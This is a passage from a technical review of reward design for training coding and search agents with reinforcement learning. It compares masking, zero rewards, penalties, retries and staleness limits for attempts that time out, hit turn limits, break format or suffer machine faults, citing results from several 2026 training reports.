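| Treatment of attempts that hit a limit | Submitted, correct | Submitted, wrong | Limit, correct | Limit, wrong |
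|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reward | +0.67 | −0.67 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| Half reward | +0.83 | −0.50 | +0.17 | −0.50 |
| Reward of 0 | +1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Reward of −1 | +1.67 | +0.33 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Masked, but counted as 0 in the average | +1.00 | −0.33 | none | none |
| Masked and left out of the average | +1.00 | −1.00 | none | none |

With a reward of −1 for hitting a limit, training would reinforce the wrong submission. Of the treatments here, only the half reward reinforces the unsubmitted fix while still clearly favoring the submitted one. The half reward matters most when the unsubmitted fix is the group's only success. That attempt then gets an advantage of +0.5, whereas masking it leaves three failures with equal rewards, from which the model learns nothing.

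Masking also doesn't discourage endless testing. If endless testing became more common, more attempts would hit a limit and fewer would be left to train on. This could explain the collapse in SWE-Master, but the published curves don't establish it.

SWE-Master's new reward differs from masking in both the forced submission and the half credit, so it's unclear which of them stabilised training. DeepSWE credits masking with reducing the text the agent wrote per step while the number of steps grew, but the published curves are thin evidence for this because they include no run without masking for comparison.

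Both experiments treat time, turn and length limits alike, so neither shows the effect of timeouts alone. In SWE-Master, the 20% of attempts that caused trouble had run out of turns or tokens. Agents run out of turns mostly because of their own choices, but they can also run out of time because the machine is slow. DeepSWE started 512 containers at once in each training step, and together with parallel experiments this overloaded the container software until it crashed. The team then spread the containers over a cluster. Where an overloaded machine can cause timeouts, masking may be a better choice for them than for attempts that use up their turns, but testing this would require separate results for each limit.

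### Other ways to treat unfinished attempts

Imitation training before reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation. Two projects used it when training agents to answer questions by searching the web, and both still found masking helpful.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SynPlanResearch-R1*, found that 10% to 15% of attempts ended without a valid answer because they exceeded the turn or token limit. They masked these attempts but kept them in the group's statistics, to make training more stable and waste fewer attempts. Suppose two of four attempts give a correct answer and two hit a limit. If the unfinished attempts count as 0, the usual formula gives each correct answer an advantage of +1. Without them, the remaining rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Keeping them in the statistics rewards finishing without directly punishing any step of an unfinished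 attempt.

Zeng and colleagues treat invalid tool calls more harshly. If the model formats a search call incorrectly, the harness immediately ends the attempt and applies a penalty, because the model controls the format.

Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCPM-Explore*, mask format errors instead, reasoning that a missing bracket is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning before it. They also discard failed attempts that take too many turns, because the decisive mistake could be anywhere, and very short successes, because the model has little left to learn from them. When they removed either the format filter or the length filter, their 4-billion-parameter model performed worse and its choices became much less varied. The length filter removes both long failures and short successes, so the experiment can't separate the effects of discarding each.

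A search agent that hits a limit usually has no answer to grade, so masking throws away few successes, whereas a repair agent like the one in SWE-Master may already have changed the project correctly. This difference may matter more than the training history. The filter in *AgentCPM-Explore* also discards only those long attempts that failed.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Arctic-SWE* for giving cut-off attempts a plain reward of 0. To test stability, they trained Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly on the same 160 repair tasks, all of which it could solve at least occasionally. Attempts that ran out of turns or tokens scored 0, as did attempts with an invalid format, and only an explicit submission could earn a reward.

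With these rules, the success rate rose to about 75%, but training began to collapse on the 42nd pass through the tasks. The collapse came with format problems. The software that reads the model's commands had been repairing malformed ones, so training reinforced the errors. The researchers then also checked the raw text and fixed several inconsistencies between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model on them. With all these changes, the success rate reached 95.8% between passes 200 and 230.

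Training can therefore stay stable over a long run when unfinished attempts get a reward of 0, at least on tasks the model can sometimes solve. The experiment also shows that a short run can miss a later collapse. Each pass took five updates, so the collapse began after about 210 updates, slightly more than the 200 steps of DeepSWE's main run. Because the surrounding software partly caused the collapse, a difference between two training curves is weak evidence about the effect of the reward alone.

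For their main runs, Liu and colleagues separated unfinished attempts from invalid ones:

| What ended the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted its work | 1 or 0, depending on the tests |
| It reached the limit on turns, total tokens or time | 0 |
| It used an invalid format or submitted incorrectly | −1 |
| A single response broke off in the middle | −1 |

They argue that an agent that runs out of turns has made a real attempt, and that penalizing it further would discourage exploration. A malformed command on the third turn gives no evidence about whether the model could fix the bug.

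The lower score also keeps a length penalty from favouring attempts that break off early. Suppose the penalty grows evenly to 0.5 over 100 turns. An attempt that uses all 100 turns and fails scores −0.5. Without a separate penalty for breaking off, an attempt that does so after two turns would score −0.01, so training would favour it over the full-length failure.

The −1 penalty for malformed attempts can also reinforce running out of turns. If six of eight attempts run out of turns and score 0, and the other two are malformed, the average reward is −0.25, so the unfinished attempts get an advantage of +0.25 and the malformed ones −0.75. A smaller penalty would have a proportionally smaller effect because this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The main run had no length penalty, and the researchers expected the −1 to make little difference there, so its good results aren't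 evidence that the −1 helps.

### Machine faults and retries

A fault outside the model should not affect what the model learns. Song and colleagues mask attempts whose container doesn't start or whose server reports an error, and they exclude container failures from the reward calculation so they don't lower the group's average.

The system in *AgentCPM-Explore* detects faults during an attempt by checking for server error codes, tool responses that exceed a time limit and unusual changes in response times. It removes attempts that fail for these reasons or gives them a neutral reward. The researchers report that training collapsed quickly without this filter, but they saw this while still building their infrastructure and show no training curve for it.

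When the tool runs the model's own code, a slow response is an unreliable sign of a machine fault, because an endless loop also exceeds the response-time limit and would go unpunished under the filter. The harness can also check the program's CPU time. A program that used ten seconds of CPU time in a ten-second run was probably busy throughout, while one that used only half a second was either waiting or short of processor time.

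*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) retries failed executions instead. It trains one model to write programs and another to write tests that expose bugs in them. The sandbox has ten seconds to respond. If execution fails, the harness waits 60 seconds and tries again, up to five attempts. A separate script checks the sandbox service every 30 seconds and restarts it if necessary. At least one check therefore happens before each retry, which makes the retry more likely to succeed if the service was faulty.

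Programs that still get no response receive a reward of 0. Wang and colleagues argue that this does no harm because all programs in the group get the same reward, which makes every advantage 0. This is correct if the whole group fails together. Their harness combines all the sandbox work of a training step into one request, so if that request failed, it would affect every group equally.

The argument fails if only one program in a group loses its result. Suppose four of eight programs are correct and the reward is either 1 or 0. If every program returns a result, each correct one has an advantage of +1. If one correct program gets no response and scores 0, the average falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.48. The lost program's advantage becomes −0.77, and the other three correct programs rise to +1.29. In Code-A1, the reward is the share of tests passed, so the lost program would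 rank below an incorrect one that passed a single test. Masking the lost program would avoid penalizing it, and leaving it out of the average would keep its score of 0 from raising the other programs' advantages.

Retries can also make a time limit more lenient than it looks. If a program finishes within the limit in half of all runs, its chance of finishing at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%. An endless loop will fail all five tries and take five times as long to reject. A harness should therefore retry freely after a container or server error, but retry after a timeout only if there are signs that the machine was overloaded.

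In the training method of Chambon and colleagues, a program loses the reward if a single correctness test falsely times out. If the test passes on a second run, the harness can reasonably count it as passed, whichever machine ran it. When a speed test succeeds on another machine, the output is right, but the time isn't comparable with the stored human times. The harness should then count the program as correct and measure its speed again on the isolated service.

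Even on that service, part of the difference between times recorded on different dates was a constant of about 53 milliseconds. That is at least half the running time for 76% of the LiveCodeBench test runs the researchers examined. A longer limit for the second run would let few more programs finish in time on LiveCodeBench, because very few test runs took between two and ten seconds.

### Separate limits for each stage

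A single time limit on a whole attempt can't show whether the model, a command or the final tests took too long, so many systems also limit the individual stages. Arctic-SWE limits each command to 60 seconds, each response to 32,768 tokens, and the whole attempt to 100 turns, 131,072 tokens and 90 minutes. A command that exceeds its limit doesn't by itself end the attempt, so an endless loop uses up a minute and one turn, and the agent can still repair the program.

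An agent can run out of time before it runs out of turns. If every command ran for the full 60 seconds, the agent would reach the 90-minute limit after at most 90 of its 100 turns. An agent in SWE-Master that used all 150 turns would have 36 seconds for each, including the time the model needs to write its response. If a DeepSWE attempt took 100 steps, the limit in its evaluation, 20 minutes would leave 12 seconds per step. A slow server could then determine how many steps an agent gets, even if no single command was slow.

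A system can also treat a timeout differently at each stage. Together AI masks an attempt that runs for more than 20 minutes, but gives a reward of 0 if the final tests take more than five minutes. The official evaluation allows 30 minutes for the tests. A correct repair whose tests take ten minutes would therefore count as a failure in training but a success on the benchmark.

### Attempts that arrive too late

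Some training systems discard attempts even when no time limit has expired. In asynchronous training, the model keeps generating attempts while the training software updates its parameters, so a long attempt can begin with one version of the model and end several versions later. The software drops attempts that are too many versions behind, because they no longer represent what the current model would do.

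In one run of Arctic-SWE, the age limit was four versions, and the system at first dropped 27 attempts per update. Much of the delay came from unevenly distributed work. The system tied each attempt to one of six engines that run the model, and at one point one engine had 186 requests while the others had eight each. Training on a group could begin only when all its attempts had finished, so a few slow attempts could make the whole group too old. After Liu and colleagues balanced the load, the system dropped 0.8 attempts per update, and the time per update fell from 22 minutes to 11.6.

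Dropping every group that contains a late attempt discards much more data than dropping only the late attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being late, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one late attempt. The remaining tasks will tend to be those on which every attempt is short.

The version limit also acts as a time limit, which gets shorter as training gets faster. If updates are 22 minutes apart, the fifth update comes 88 to 110 minutes after an attempt starts, around or after the 90-minute limit on the attempt itself. If they are 11.6 minutes apart, it comes after 46 to 58 minutes. An attempt that takes an hour would be recent enough for the slower system but too old for the faster one. Liu and colleagues allowed eight versions in the main run with Qwen3.5-4B, which leaves more room for long attempts, and four in the main run with the larger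 Qwen3.5-9B.

This could make a model's attempts shorter over time, because training reinforces short successes and leaves out the longest ones. *AgentCPM-Explore* describes a related bias, in which short attempts finish sooner and so reach the training software first, and its filter for very short successes is partly a response to this. But the Arctic-SWE comparison measured dropped attempts, version lag and time per update, not changes in the length of the agent's work.

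The nearest evidence is from DeepSWE, where the number of steps per attempt grew even though training masked every attempt that hit a limit. Discarding long attempts therefore doesn't always make a model's attempts shorter, although the number of steps might have grown faster without masking. A direct test would train copies of one model with different version limits, keep the load balanced, and compare the length of their attempts on the same tasks.
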